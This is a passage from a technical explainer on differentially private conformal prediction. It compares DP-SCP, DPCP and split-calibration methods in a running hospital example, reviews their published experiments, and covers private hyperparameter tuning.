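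3. Sort the scores and take the 4,501st smallest as the threshold. This rank is 0.9 × 5,001, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with an 80% chance of returning gets the set {return}. A patient with a 60% chance gets both outcomes, which is correct but uninformative.

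The guarantee depends on exchangeability. A list of random quantities is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its joint distribution, as with independent draws from one population. Since neither the 5,000 calibration patients nor the new patient was used to train the model, their 5,001 scores are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new patient's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 5,001, and it falls at or below the threshold with probability 4,501/5,001, or 90.002%. The argument assumes nothing else about the model, so a poor model still gives the right coverage, though its sets are large.

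The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples. For a particular sample of 5,000, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 0.4 percentage points.

The threshold is one patient's exact score, so the hospital has to add noise before publishing it. *Private Prediction Sets* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) divides the range of scores into bins and chooses a bin edge with the exponential mechanism. It raises the target slightly to make up for the noise, from 90% to about 90.8% with 5,000 calibration records, 5,000 bins and ε = 1.

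*Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (Romanus and Molinari, 2025) instead finds the threshold with a noisy binary search. At each step the algorithm counts the scores below the midpoint of the current range, adds Gaussian noise, and keeps the upper or lower half accordingly. At the paper's default precision, a search between 0 and 1 takes 34 steps. At μ = 1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 5.8 patients, and the paper's bound puts the final threshold within 22 ranks of the target with 95% probability. Among 5,000 records, 22 ranks is about 0.4 percentage points of coverage.

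### Why reused records break the guarantee

If the hospital trains on all 10,000 records and then scores the same patients, their scores are no longer exchangeable with a new patient's, because the model was not trained on the new patient's record.

The patients' scores would be exchangeable if the model had trained on all 10,001 patients, including the new one, using an algorithm that ignores the order of the records. Cho and Awan illustrate why order matters with an algorithm that outputs the first record as its model. If the score is the distance from the model, only the first patient's score is always zero. DP-SGD with random batches meets the condition because it treats all records alike.

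But the hospital cannot train on the new patient, because it does not know the outcome yet. Full conformal prediction avoids this problem by training one model for each possible outcome. For 1,000 new patients and two outcomes, that is 2,000 models, and each would have to run at μ = 0.022 to stay within a total budget of μ = 1. Leave-one-out methods would train 10,000 models, each leaving out a different patient, at μ = 0.01 each.

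Two methods from 2026 train a single private model on the 10,000 records and use the privacy guarantee to bound how far it is from the ideal model, whose training data differ by one record. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that small departures from exchangeability cause only small losses of coverage even without privacy. Bounding the departure usually requires assumptions about the data, but with private training the bound comes from the algorithm.

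### What privacy alone guarantees

Cho and Awan found exactly how much coverage the privacy guarantee ensures. An attacker could guess that a patient was not in the training data whenever the prediction set misses that patient's true outcome. If the patient was in the data, the ideal method misses with probability at most α, so the attacker's false-alarm rate is at most α. The privacy guarantee then sets a minimum for the attacker's other error rate, the probability of failing to notice that a patient was absent. The attacker makes this error exactly when the set contains a new patient's true outcome, so the probability of this error is the coverage for new patients.

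They write this minimum as f(α). Under μ-GDP it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), as in the definition. Under (ε, δ)-DP it is 1 − δ − e^ε · α for the values in the table, which treats δ as negligible. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| ε | Guaranteed coverage when aiming for 90% | Aim that guarantees 90% | Extra interval width from the higher aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89.5% | 90.5% | 1% |
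| 0.5 | 83.5% | 93.9% | 14% |
| 1 | 72.8% | 96.3% | 27% |
| 2 | 26.1% | 98.6% | 50% |

For the hospital's total budget of μ = 1, the guaranteed coverage is 61%. Someone who knew only that ε = 4.38 and δ = 10⁻⁵ could guarantee just 1%. These figures leave out a small further loss from noise in the threshold search.

Nobody can prove a higher minimum from the privacy guarantee alone, because Cho and Awan constructed cases where coverage is arbitrarily close to the current one. In their example, the algorithm publishes a noisy count for each possible record, and there are so many possible records that a new patient's record almost never appears in the data. Coverage depends on whether the count includes the patient, so the prediction rule in effect tests whether the patient's record was in the data. No hospital would use such a rule, and a threshold on a model's errors depends much less on any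 one patient, so its actual coverage can be far above the minimum.

### Aiming higher

In the method of Wu and colleagues, called DPCP, the hospital allows for the worst case by lowering the error level before it sets the threshold. If training is (ε₁, δ)-DP, the new error level is

α₁ = e^(−ε₁) · (α − δ).

At ε₁ = 0.5 and a 90% target, the error level falls from 10% to 6.1%. It then falls by another 2/(nε₂) before the exponential mechanism chooses the threshold with a second budget, ε₂. For 10,000 records and ε₂ = 0.5, this second reduction is only 0.04 percentage points.

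Wu and colleagues first analyse a version with an exact threshold, which is not private. Its coverage is at least 1 − α − e^ε₁/(n + 1), so with 10,000 records and ε₁ = 0.5, any shortfall from 1 − α is under 0.02 percentage points. Besides private training, the proof requires only that the ideal scores be exchangeable, which is true when the patients are independent and the algorithm ignores their order.

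The fully private version needs two more assumptions. The first is that the noisy threshold is not too low on average. The second is that, for each threshold the mechanism might choose, the probability that a new score exceeds it, given the actual data and model, is at most e^ε₁ times an error level calculated from the training scores, plus δ. The second comes close to assuming the result, because it requires every candidate threshold to be valid already. It must also hold for practically every dataset the hospital might draw. The hospital cannot check this from its own records, and Wu and colleagues call for conditions that are easier to verify.

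The higher target also gives more coverage than needed when the model barely overfits. At ε₁ = 0.5, its coverage would be about 94% instead of 90%, regardless of how many records the hospital had. Wu and colleagues prove that their intervals approach the ideal ones, but only if the privacy budget shrinks as the sample grows. The method therefore suits small budgets, where the correction is slight.

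For larger budgets, GDP accounting could reduce the waste, as Wu and colleagues suggest. If the hospital trains at μ = 0.71, which is ε = 2.94 at δ = 10⁻⁵, their formula raises the target coverage to 99.5%. Under GDP, the same argument gives an error level of Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − μ), for a target of 97.7%.

### DP-SCP and its two variants

Cho and Awan's method, DP-SCP, relies on the stability of the particular training algorithm. The hospital uses part of its privacy budget to train on all its records, scores the same records, and uses the rest on a noisy binary search for the threshold. With 10,000 records and a 90% target, the search looks for the 9,001st smallest score. If the search takes 14 steps, and training and the search split μ = 1 equally, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 5.3 patients.

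The search returns the upper end of its final range, whereas Romanus and Molinari return the midpoint. If noise never makes the search discard the target, the upper end stays at or above the target, while the midpoint may fall below it. To see how noise can cause this mistake, suppose ten patients have scores of 1 to 10 and the target is the ninth. Eight scores are below a midpoint of 8.5, but noise of +1 makes the count nine, so the search discards everything above 8.5. It can then never return to 9, so the threshold is too low.

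The two variants search for different ranks:

- **DP-SCP-F** adds two margins to the target rank, one for noise in the search and one for the difference between the actual and the ideal model. With the settings above and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the margin for noise is about 22 ranks, or 0.2 percentage points of coverage.
- **DP-SCP-A** adds neither margin. Its sets are smaller, but its coverage can fall below 90% in finite samples.

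### How much does one record move the model?

The margin for the difference between models depends on how much the trained model changes when one patient joins the data. To bound this change, Cho and Awan compare two runs of DP-SGD, one with the new patient and one without, that use the same random batches and noise. The runs are identical until a batch includes the new patient.

If the new patient is never selected during training, the models are the same. But with a 1% chance of selection per step, the patient has a 63% chance of being selected at least once in 100 steps, which is about one pass through the data. A bound that treats every selection as a failure therefore guarantees only about 27% coverage, which is too low to be useful.

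A better bound follows the two runs after they separate. Clipping limits how far one gradient can push them apart. If the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually as the parameters change, later steps increase the gap only at a limited rate. With batches of the expected size, the expected distance between the models is at most

(C/(nS)) · (e^(S·H) − 1),

where C is the clipping length, S measures how quickly the gradient can change, and H is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If H stays bounded as n grows, the distance is of order 1/n. The loss need not be convex. The noise cancels out because both runs use the same noise, so the bound would also hold for clipped training without privacy.

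The exponential makes the bound very sensitive to the length of training. With C = S = 1 and 10,000 records, the bound on the expected distance is 0.00017 when H = 1 and 2.2 when H = 10. A run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 has H = 10.

Converting the distance between models into coverage takes three further assumptions:

- A small change in the model's parameters changes every score by at most a constant K times as much.
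- No two ideal scores are exactly equal.
- Not too many scores lie just below the threshold. The probability that a score falls in a narrow band there is at most a constant B times the width of the band.

Under these assumptions, if the two models are within u of each other with probability 1 − p, the difference between them lowers coverage by at most 2BKu + p. Both variants approach 90% coverage as the sample grows if the distance between the models is of order 1/n.

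Cho and Awan verify these conditions for some simpler models. In linear regression with bounded inputs, K is the largest possible norm of a patient's measurement vector. B is finite if the noise in the outcomes has a bounded density and no patient's outcome influences the fitted values too much. The search also needs a public range for the scores, which is automatic for probabilities but in regression requires knowing the possible range of outcomes in advance.

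For a neural network, K can be very large and is usually unknown. Common networks that use the ReLU function also lack a smooth loss, because ReLU has a kink at zero. The hospital cannot simply test for stability. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) proves limits on any test that treats the algorithm as a black box. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends this to all kinds of data and finds that, when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only universally valid way to certify stability. The hospital therefore needs a proof for its own training algorithm. In one image experiment with 13,671 records, Cho and Awan set the margin for the difference between models at 10 ranks, compared with a √n of about 117.

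### The size of the safety margin

For DP-SGD, the theoretical margin is of order √n ranks, although the expected distance between the models is only of order 1/n. The margin is larger because the argument converts the expected distance into a probability bound. If the expected distance is E, then by Markov's inequality the distance exceeds √E with probability at most √E. Setting u and p to √E gives a total of (2BK + 1)√E, which is of order 1/√n when E is of order 1/n.

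Suppose BK = 1 and E = 1/n. With 10,000 records, the margin would be 301 ranks, so the hospital would aim for 93% coverage instead of 90%. With normally distributed errors, its intervals would be about 10% wider. With a million records, the margin would be 0.3 percentage points and the intervals about 1% wider.

The statistical gain from training on all the records shrinks at the same rate, so whether DP-SCP-F gives smaller sets than splitting the records depends on constants that the hospital does not know. DP-SCP-A avoids widening its sets, but its guaranteed coverage falls short of 90% by an amount of the same order.

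The comparison is clearer for strongly convex models trained by output perturbation, which fits the model exactly and then adds noise to its parameters. Adding one patient always moves such a model by at most c/n for some constant c, so p can be essentially zero. Cho and Awan's theorem then requires a margin of only about 2BKc + 1 ranks for the difference between models, however many records there are. With BK = 1 and c = 1, that is three ranks out of 10,000, or 0.03 percentage points of coverage, and the hospital keeps almost all of the gain from using every record.

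## What did experiments with full-sample calibration find?

Training and calibrating on all the records usually gave smaller prediction sets than dividing them between the two steps. On real data, the sets were 1% to 7% smaller in most settings, but at the smallest privacy budget on one dataset, dividing the records worked much better. Cho and Awan tested DP-SCP, and Wu and colleagues tested DPCP, both with a target of 90% coverage.

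### House prices and blood cells

Cho and Awan used two public datasets. California Housing has 20,640 records with eight features each, and the task is to predict a house price. BloodMNIST contains photographs of eight types of blood cells. In each of 30 repetitions, they set aside a new random fifth of the records for testing, which left 16,512 housing records and 13,671 blood-cell records. They trained small neural networks with DP-SGD. For the photographs, a larger network already trained on public images first turned each picture into 512 numbers, so only the small network learned from the private records.

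The experiments used total budgets of ε = 0.5, 1 and 2, with δ = 10⁻⁵. DP-SCP trained on all the records at ε/2 and used the rest of the budget to calibrate on the same records. The baseline was the split method of Romanus and Molinari, which trained on a random half of the records and calibrated on the other half, using the full ε for each step.

| Test | ε | Divided records | DP-SCP-A | DP-SCP-F |
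|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices: interval width | 0.5 | 2.17 | 2.05 | 2.14 |
| House prices: interval width | 1 | 2.17 | 2.02 | 2.08 |
| House prices: interval width | 2 | 2.17 | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Blood cells: types per set | 0.5 | 2.62 | 4.20 | 5.70 |
| Blood cells: types per set | 1 | 1.81 | 1.77 | 1.82 |
| Blood cells: types per set | 2 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.73 |

On the housing data, training on all the records cut the root mean squared test error by about 6% at every privacy budget, for example from $72,600 to $68,200 at ε = 0.5. DP-SCP-A, the variant without safety margins, narrowed the prediction intervals by 5.7% at ε = 0.5 and by 6.9% at the two larger budgets. DP-SCP-F, which includes safety margins to protect coverage, narrowed them by 1.2%, 4.5% and 5.5% as the budget increased. Average coverage was between 90.0% and 90.9% for every method.

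The gains on blood cells were smaller. DP-SCP-A's sets were 2.4% smaller than the baseline's at ε = 1 and 0.9% smaller at ε = 2, while DP-SCP-F's were slightly larger than the baseline's at both budgets. At ε = 0.5 the baseline's sets were clearly smaller, with 2.62 cell types per set against 4.20.

Cho and Awan nevertheless mark DP-SCP-A as the best method at ε = 0.5 in their table of results. They exclude any method whose 95% confidence interval for coverage lies entirely below 90%, and this rule excluded the baseline, whose interval ran from 89.2% to 89.99%. The baseline's average coverage was 89.6%, which is a small shortfall given that its sets contained 1.6 fewer cell types on average.

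### Why the search returned the top score

The failure at ε = 0.5 came mostly from 9 of the 30 runs. In those runs DP-SCP-A's threshold was 1, the highest possible score, so every set contained all eight cell types and was useless.

The binary search halved the range of scores ten times and returned the upper end of the final range, which was 1/1024 wide. If the model gives the true cell type a probability below about 0.001 for more than 10% of cells, the 90% point lies in the top 1/1024 of the scores, and the search returns 1. The model trained at ε = 0.25 had an accuracy of only 64%, which was poor enough for this to happen.

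In the other 21 runs, DP-SCP-A's sets averaged 2.58 cell types, about the same as the baseline's 2.62, with coverage of about 90.5%. These were the runs with lower scores, so the comparison somewhat favors DP-SCP-A. DP-SCP-F aims for a higher rank, and its search returned a value of 1 in 17 of the 30 runs.

The baseline could not fail in this way because it returned the midpoint of the final range, and that midpoint is at most 0.9995. More search steps would probably also have helped DP-SCP. Cho and Awan's theorem for DP-SCP-A uses about log₂ n steps, which is 14 for this dataset, while the experiment used 10. With 14 steps, the final range would be 16 times narrower, but each count would have 18% more noise.

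### How much of the budget should training get?

Giving training a larger share of the privacy budget also removed the failure. Cho and Awan repeated the experiments with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of ε allocated to training. The table shows the average number of cell types per set for DP-SCP-A.

| Share of ε for training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.00 | 2.22 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 4.20 | 1.77 | 1.70 |
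| 70% | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| Divided records, full ε for each step | 2.62 | 1.81 | 1.72 |

When training received 90% of the ε = 0.5 budget, accuracy rose from 64% to 73% and the prediction sets shrank to 1.83 types, 30% smaller than the baseline's. The standard deviation of the noise on each count in the threshold search nearly doubled, from 28 records to 54, but 54 is only 0.4% of the 13,671 records.

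Halving ε also gave training less than half of the budget as measured by μ², which adds up across steps. A total of ε = 1 corresponds to μ of about 0.27. Training at ε = 0.5 uses μ of about 0.14, which is only 28% of the total μ², and calibration got the other 72%. Dividing μ² equally gives training about 70% of ε, and in that row of the table DP-SCP-A beats the baseline at all three budgets.

Earlier work also suggests that training needs most of the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared private and ordinary versions of training and calibration on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Private training at ε = 8 lowered accuracy from 73% to 67% and made the prediction sets noticeably larger. Private calibration on 5,000 records made them very slightly larger.

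Giving training a higher share of ε suits DP-SCP-F less well, because its margin grows with the noise in the search. On the housing data at ε = 0.5, its intervals widened from 2.14 to 2.21 when training's share rose from 50% to 90%, making them wider than the baseline's 2.17. DP-SCP-A's intervals narrowed slightly, from 2.05 to 2.03.

The sweep was not private. A hospital that ran it on its own records would have to count all four runs against its privacy budget. Cho and Awan fixed the 50% share before their final experiments and did not choose it from the sweep. A hospital could likewise fix a high share in advance, based on results from other people's data.

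### Does the private model overfit?

In Cho and Awan's non-private test on the blood cell data, reusing the training records for calibration gave only 83% coverage. The model classified 93.3% of its training records correctly but only 86.6% of new ones, so the training scores were too low. The threshold was 0.41, compared with 0.83 when the calibration records were separate. The prediction sets contained 0.93 cell types on average, so some were empty. On the housing data, coverage was 86.0%.

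Private training nearly removed this problem. DP-SCP-A has no correction for reused records, yet its coverage was 89.8% on blood cells at ε = 1 and 90.0% at ε = 2, and 90.1% on housing at all three budgets. These rates are far above the minimum that the privacy guarantee alone ensures.

The private models' low accuracy, as well as the noise, may explain their good coverage. They were much less accurate than the non-private models, and a model that fits its training records poorly cannot overfit them as much. A more accurate private model could need a correction that these did not.

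In a separate simulation, Cho and Awan directly measured how much adding one record changes a private model. They trained a logistic regression with ten features on 1,000 artificial records, then trained it again with one more record, using the same random batches and noise. They repeated this 30 times at each privacy budget (ε = 0.5, 1 and 2). The two models stayed almost identical throughout training at all three budgets, although a smaller ε left both further from the true parameters. A neural network could be less stable than this small convex model.

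### Comparison with the two-term formula

These experiments can test a prediction of the formula A/√n + B/(nε). DP-SCP trained on twice as many records as the baseline with half the ε, so the privacy terms, B/(nε), are equal and any gain has to come from the statistical term, A/√n. The predicted gain is 0.41 · A/√n for any ε, where n is the full number of records.

The housing results fit this prediction. Training on all records lowered the squared error by about 0.061 at ε = 0.5, 0.065 at ε = 1 and 0.066 at ε = 2.

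The blood-cell results do not fit the formula. The gain in accuracy was 1.4 percentage points at ε = 0.5, 0.4 at ε = 1 and zero at ε = 2, where both models classified 74.4% of the test records correctly. The formula describes excess risk, which need not move exactly with accuracy, but it does not imply that the gain should vanish.

The allocation sweep points to an explanation. Multiplying each total budget by training's share gives the ε that the model actually trained with:

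| ε for training, all records | Accuracy on blood cells |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 47.2% |
| 0.25 | 63.9% |
| 0.35 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 73.4% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% |
| 1 | 74.4% |
| 1.8 | 74.0% |

Private accuracy stops rising at about 74% as the privacy budget grows, while the same network trained without privacy on the same records reached 86.6%. Finite-sample error cannot explain the 12-point gap, because the non-private model learned from the same sample. Noise cannot explain it either, because a larger budget no longer helped. Clipping and the training settings are likelier causes, and the formula has no term for the errors they introduce. The private runs, for example, used plain gradient steps, while the non-private ones used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

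The blood-cell runs also isolate the effect of extra records unusually well. Both methods took 1,500 steps with about 256 records per batch. DP-SCP had half the ε, but each record was half as likely to enter a batch, so the noise per step was nearly the same. At ε = 2, drawing batches from twice as many records did not change accuracy.

The good fit on the housing data may therefore be partly a coincidence. The private model's squared error was 0.46 at ε = 2, compared with 0.26 without privacy, and quadrupling the budget from ε = 0.5 lowered the error by only about 1%. As with the blood cells, neither term of the formula explains a gap that large.

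On the housing data, however, Cho and Awan fixed the number of passes through the training records at 100, not the number of steps. With batches of 256, that is about 6,450 steps on all the records and 3,225 on half of them. If the model was still improving when training stopped, some of the 6% gain may come from the extra steps rather than the extra records. Training the baseline for 200 passes would show how much.

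### Artificial data of different sizes

Cho and Awan also generated classification problems with five classes and between 10,000 and 30,000 records, again with 30 repetitions and half of ε for training. These runs gave the largest gains. The table shows the average number of classes per set.

| Records | ε | Divided records | DP-SCP-A | DP-SCP-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.34 | 2.98 | 3.24 |
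| 20,000 | 0.5 | 2.86 | 2.47 | 2.59 |
| 30,000 | 0.5 | 2.54 | 2.20 | 2.28 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 2.80 | 2.31 | 2.34 |
| 30,000 | 2 | 2.49 | 2.07 | 2.09 |

DP-SCP-A's sets were between 11% and 19% smaller than the baseline's at every sample size and privacy budget, and its coverage was between 90% and 91%. DP-SCP-F's sets were also smaller than the baseline's in every setting, and its margins enlarged them less as the sample grew. At ε = 0.5, its sets were 9% larger than DP-SCP-A's with 10,000 records and 3.5% larger with 30,000.

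At ε = 2, the data-splitting baseline gave 2.80 classes per set with 20,000 records, and DP-SCP-A, which reuses the data, gave 2.78 with 10,000. With 30,000 and 15,000 records, they gave 2.49 and 2.47. The baseline therefore needed about twice as many records to match DP-SCP-A, as the two-term formula predicts when privacy noise is small. But every run made 50 passes, so the methods that matched had also taken equal numbers of training steps, and these results don't show how much of the benefit came from more records and how much from longer training.

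### The safety margin was not the theorem's

In the blood-cell experiment, Cho and Awan fixed DP-SCP-F's margin for reused records at 10 ranks for every privacy budget, rather than deriving it from their theorem.

Their bound on how far one record can move the model would be useless here in any case. It grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, which was 150 in this experiment (1,500 steps at 0.1). If the constant for how quickly the gradient can change is 1, the bound is more than 10⁶⁰. The network also uses ReLU units, which do not meet the smoothness condition.

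DP-SCP-F's good coverage is therefore an experimental result for these datasets, and the theorem does not guarantee it. At ε = 1, its target was about 74 ranks above DP-SCP-A's, with 64 to allow for noise in the search and 10 as a margin. The extra ranks raised coverage by 0.6 percentage points and made the sets 2.9% larger. If set size kept growing at the same rate, a margin of √n, or 117 ranks, would make the sets about 7% larger than DP-SCP-A's, which would more than cancel DP-SCP-F's 2.4% gain over the baseline.

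### An equal division handicaps the baseline

Cho and Awan tried four ways of dividing the budget but only one way of dividing the records, half and half. Calibration needs far fewer records than training, so a 90/10 split would probably be a stronger baseline. Under the two-term formula, training on half of the records raises the statistical term by 41%, while training on 90% raises it by only 5%. Against that baseline, the 6% gain on the housing data might shrink to about 1%.

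A 90/10 baseline would have a less stable threshold because it would calibrate on 1,651 housing records instead of 8,256. Its true coverage would typically differ from 90% by 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.3. By the formula, a suitable division of the budget would still do at least as well as a well-chosen division of the records, but the advantage could be too small to matter.

### Stronger privacy and a weaker baseline

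Wu and colleagues tested DPCP on nine datasets, seven with numerical outcomes and two of images. The regression datasets included smaller ones, such as bike rentals, and larger ones, such as the power consumption of a Moroccan city, with 52,416 records. They used half of each regression dataset for testing and trained linear models on the rest with a total privacy budget of ε = 0.1. They repeated each experiment 100 times, except the one on CIFAR-10, which they ran 10 times because it required more computation.

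DPCP's intervals were shorter than those of the baseline, the split method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, and its coverage was closer to 90%. On the smaller datasets, the baseline almost always chose the largest score as its threshold, so its intervals covered nearly everything but were too wide to be very informative.

The comparison favours DPCP because of how Wu and colleagues set the budgets:

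| Method | Records per step | ε per step | Records × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPCP | n | ε/2 | nε/2 |
| Split baseline, as tested | n/2 | ε/2 | nε/4 |
| Split baseline, as parallel composition allows | n/2 | ε | nε/2 |

The baseline's two steps used separate records, so each could have used the whole ε under the same overall guarantee. In the experiments, each step used only half of ε, which doubled the baseline's privacy noise. This matters more at ε = 0.1, where noise is a large part of the error, than at ε = 2.

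DPCP also raises its target coverage less to allow for noise in the threshold. The formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues includes a logarithm of the number of bins, which DPCP's correction does not. On the power data, DPCP's target is about 90.6%. The older formula gives the baseline a target of about 94% at ε = 0.05 and would give about 92% at ε = 0.1. Running the baseline at the fair budget of ε = 0.1 would therefore have removed about half of its excess coverage.

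A fair budget would not have helped the baseline on the smallest dataset, which contains crime statistics for 1,994 communities. With only 498 records left for calibration, the formula would raise the target above 100% even at ε = 0.1, so the method would still return the largest score. DPCP's advantage there comes largely from its smaller correction, which relies on the extra assumptions in DPCP's coverage proof.

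The same is true of Wu and colleagues' simulation of a one-parameter model. With 2,000 records and ε = 0.05 for training, the noise on that parameter has a scale of 0.3 under DPCP and 0.6 under the baseline, while the outcomes have a standard deviation of about 5. Both models are nearly perfect, so almost all of the difference in interval length must come from the threshold.

Romanus and Molinari had found that the older split method does badly at small budgets. In their simulation with two classes and 2,400 calibration records, it covered 100% of cases at ε = 0.1 by including both classes in almost every set. Their own split method covered 90% with 1.40 classes per set. But they appear to have set their method's zCDP parameter ρ equal to ε, and ρ = 0.1 corresponds to an ε of about 1.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, a much weaker guarantee. If so, the comparison overstates their method's advantage. Cho and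 Awan calculated the noise for their version of this baseline with their own Rényi accounting, so the error does not affect their results.

Neither team compared DP-SCP with DPCP, but DPCP would probably do worse at the budgets in Cho and Awan's experiments. With a total budget of ε = 1, half of it used for training, DPCP's correction for reused records would make the intervals about 14% wider if the errors were normally distributed. That is twice the 6.9% that DP-SCP-A gained on the housing data.

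## Should settings be chosen on held-out records or with part of the budget?

The hospital should usually choose its settings with part of the privacy budget and hold out only the few records it needs to score the candidates. If it instead divides the records among the candidate settings, each model trains on too little data.

Settings include the learning rate, the clipping length, the caps on extreme values, the choice of features and the strength of regularisation, which is a penalty on large parameters. A bad choice can do more damage than the privacy noise. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2011) trained a private logistic regression at ε = 0.1 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was wrong 22% of the time with the best regularisation strength they tried, and 82% of the time with a strength about 30 times smaller.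 Always guessing "no" would be wrong 25% of the time.

Without privacy, that smaller weight gave a lower error (17%) than the larger one (19%). So the hospital can't tune an ordinary model and copy its settings to the private one, even if the tuning leaked nothing. A private model needs a stronger penalty, because the penalty limits how much one record can change the model.

### A separate part of the records for each candidate

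Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed this procedure for choosing among m candidate settings:

1. Divide the records into m + 1 equal parts.
2. Train one model on each of m parts, each with a different setting and the full ε.
3. Count the mistakes z that each model makes on the remaining part.
4. Release one model, chosen at random with probability proportional to e^(−εz/2).

Each patient is in only one part, so the whole procedure costs ε. The list of candidates must not depend on the records.

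The random choice in step 4 reduces accuracy only slightly. With probability 95%, the released model makes at most 2 ln(20m)/ε more mistakes on the scoring part than the best candidate. For ten candidates and ε = 1, that is about 11 extra mistakes. If the hospital divides 10,000 records into 11 parts, the scoring part has 909 records, so 11 extra mistakes raise the error rate on that part by 1.2 percentage points.

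Training on one eleventh of the data does much more harm, because it multiplies the statistical term by √11 (about 3.3) and the privacy term by 11. In the running example with A = 1, B = 10 and a budget of 1, the excess risk rises from 0.011 to 0.044.

Chaudhuri and colleagues judged their income dataset of 45,220 records too small for private tuning. They instead tested the procedure on a dataset of about five million network connections, where each of five candidates could be trained on 60,000 to 120,000 records.

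### Training every candidate on all the records

If the hospital trains ten models on all 10,000 records, the models must share the privacy budget. When the ε values add, each model gets a tenth of ε, and the excess risk is 0.020. Under GDP, each gets 0.32μ, and the excess risk is 0.013. Both figures are well below 0.044.

Without noise, the weakest penalty always fits the training records best, so a hospital that scores models on those records may choose a setting that overfits. It can instead hold out 1,000 records for scoring, which shrinks the training set by 10% rather than 91%. Each candidate's training and scoring then use separate records, so by parallel composition both can use that candidate's full share of the budget. The budget is still split among the ten candidates.

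With 100 candidates, each model gets only a tenth of μ under GDP.

### Stopping at random

Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, removed the dependence on the number of candidates. Suppose that training and scoring one candidate satisfies ε-DP. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick a candidate setting at random.
2. Train a model with it, score the model and keep both results secret.
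3. Stop with a small probability γ. Otherwise return to step 1.

When the algorithm stops, it releases the best-scoring model so far. The total cost is 3ε, whether there are ten candidates or a thousand.

To see why stopping at random helps, suppose that a run scores badly with probability 0.5 if Alice is in the data and 0.45 if she is not. If the hospital always did exactly ten runs and released the best, a bad released model would mean that all ten had scored badly, which is 2.9 times as likely with Alice as without her. If the hospital instead stops with probability γ = 0.1 after each run, a bad model may only mean that it stopped early, and the ratio falls to 1.20. As γ shrinks, the average number of runs grows without limit, but the ratio never rises above about 1.22.

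The factor of 3 comes from an exact formula. Let p be the probability that one run produces a particular model and score, p₀ the probability that a run scores higher, and p₁ the probability that it scores at least as high. The algorithm releases that model and score with probability

γp / [(p₀(1 − γ) + γ)(p₁(1 − γ) + γ)].

Alice's record can change each of p, p₀ and p₁ by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the whole expression by a factor of at most e^(3ε).

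If the hospital knows in advance which score is good enough, it can stop at the first model that reaches it, and the privacy loss falls to about 2ε. Liu and Talwar proved that no algorithm of this kind can avoid the factor of 2. Papernot and Steinke later showed that drawing the number of runs from other distributions can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 2ε without a known target. Their analysis also covers Rényi DP, which the hospital needs for DP-SGD.

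Random stopping has little advantage over plain composition when there are few candidates. With ten, each run gets 0.32μ under GDP composition and a third of ε under random stopping. The advantage is large with a hundred candidates.

### The price in computation

Random stopping requires many more training runs. Suppose only one of the ten settings is good. Each run uses it with probability 1/10, and half of the runs that use it score at or above its median. To release a model at least that good with probability 95%, the hospital needs γ = 0.0025, which means 400 runs on average. Without privacy, five runs of each setting, or 50 in total, would be enough.

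In *Privacy-Computation Trade-Offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection*, Talwar (2025) proved that part of this extra work is unavoidable. If an algorithm succeeds half the time, each further run without privacy halves the chance that every run fails, so 20 runs bring it down to about one in a million. To reach the same failure chance with privacy, the hospital can do 20 runs and use up to 20ε of its budget, or it can use random stopping, which needs only 3ε but takes about a million runs.

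Talwar showed that if the privacy loss stays within a constant multiple of ε, the number of runs must grow as a power of 1/γ, where γ is now the probability of failure. With K candidates, the number must grow as K times such a power. This holds even when the hospital knows the target score.

A hospital that accepts a 5% chance of a poor choice can manage a few hundred runs of a small model. For a large network, the number of runs may be the tighter constraint. Israel's Ministry of Health has used Liu and Talwar's algorithm in releasing data on 2014 births.

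### Paying only for the model that comes out

Random stopping assumes that every candidate has the same ε. But a hospital may want the smallest ε that gives acceptable accuracy. The obvious method is to start with a small ε and double it until the model passes a private accuracy test. If the hospital needs ε = 1.1, it trains at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, for a total of 3.75. The total can be up to four times the ε it needed.

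The tuning algorithm in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) has a privacy loss of about 2εᵢ when it releases a model trained with budget εᵢ, even if it also trained and rejected models with larger budgets. The guarantee is called "ex-post" because the privacy loss depends on the output.

The idea is easier to see in a simpler algorithm, which compares a series of noisy scores with a noisy threshold and stops at the first score that reaches it. Adding Alice's record changes each score by at most 1. Raising the threshold by 1 makes up for this change in all the rejected candidates at once, so together they add only a small ε′ to the privacy loss. Only the accepted candidate also needs its own noise shifted, by up to 2, which adds 2εᵢ. The total is 2εᵢ + ε′, however many candidates the algorithm rejected.

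The hospital still has to reserve enough budget for the candidate with the largest ε, because it can't know beforehand which one will be selected. But a privacy filter can subtract the actual loss afterwards. With a total of ε = 4 and candidates at 0.5, 1 and 2, a hospital that releases the model trained at 0.5 has used about 1 and has about 3 left for calibration.

### Choosing first, then training again

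The hospital can use a small part of the privacy budget on the runs that compare settings and save most of it for the final run, because the comparison runs only have to rank the settings, not produce good models.

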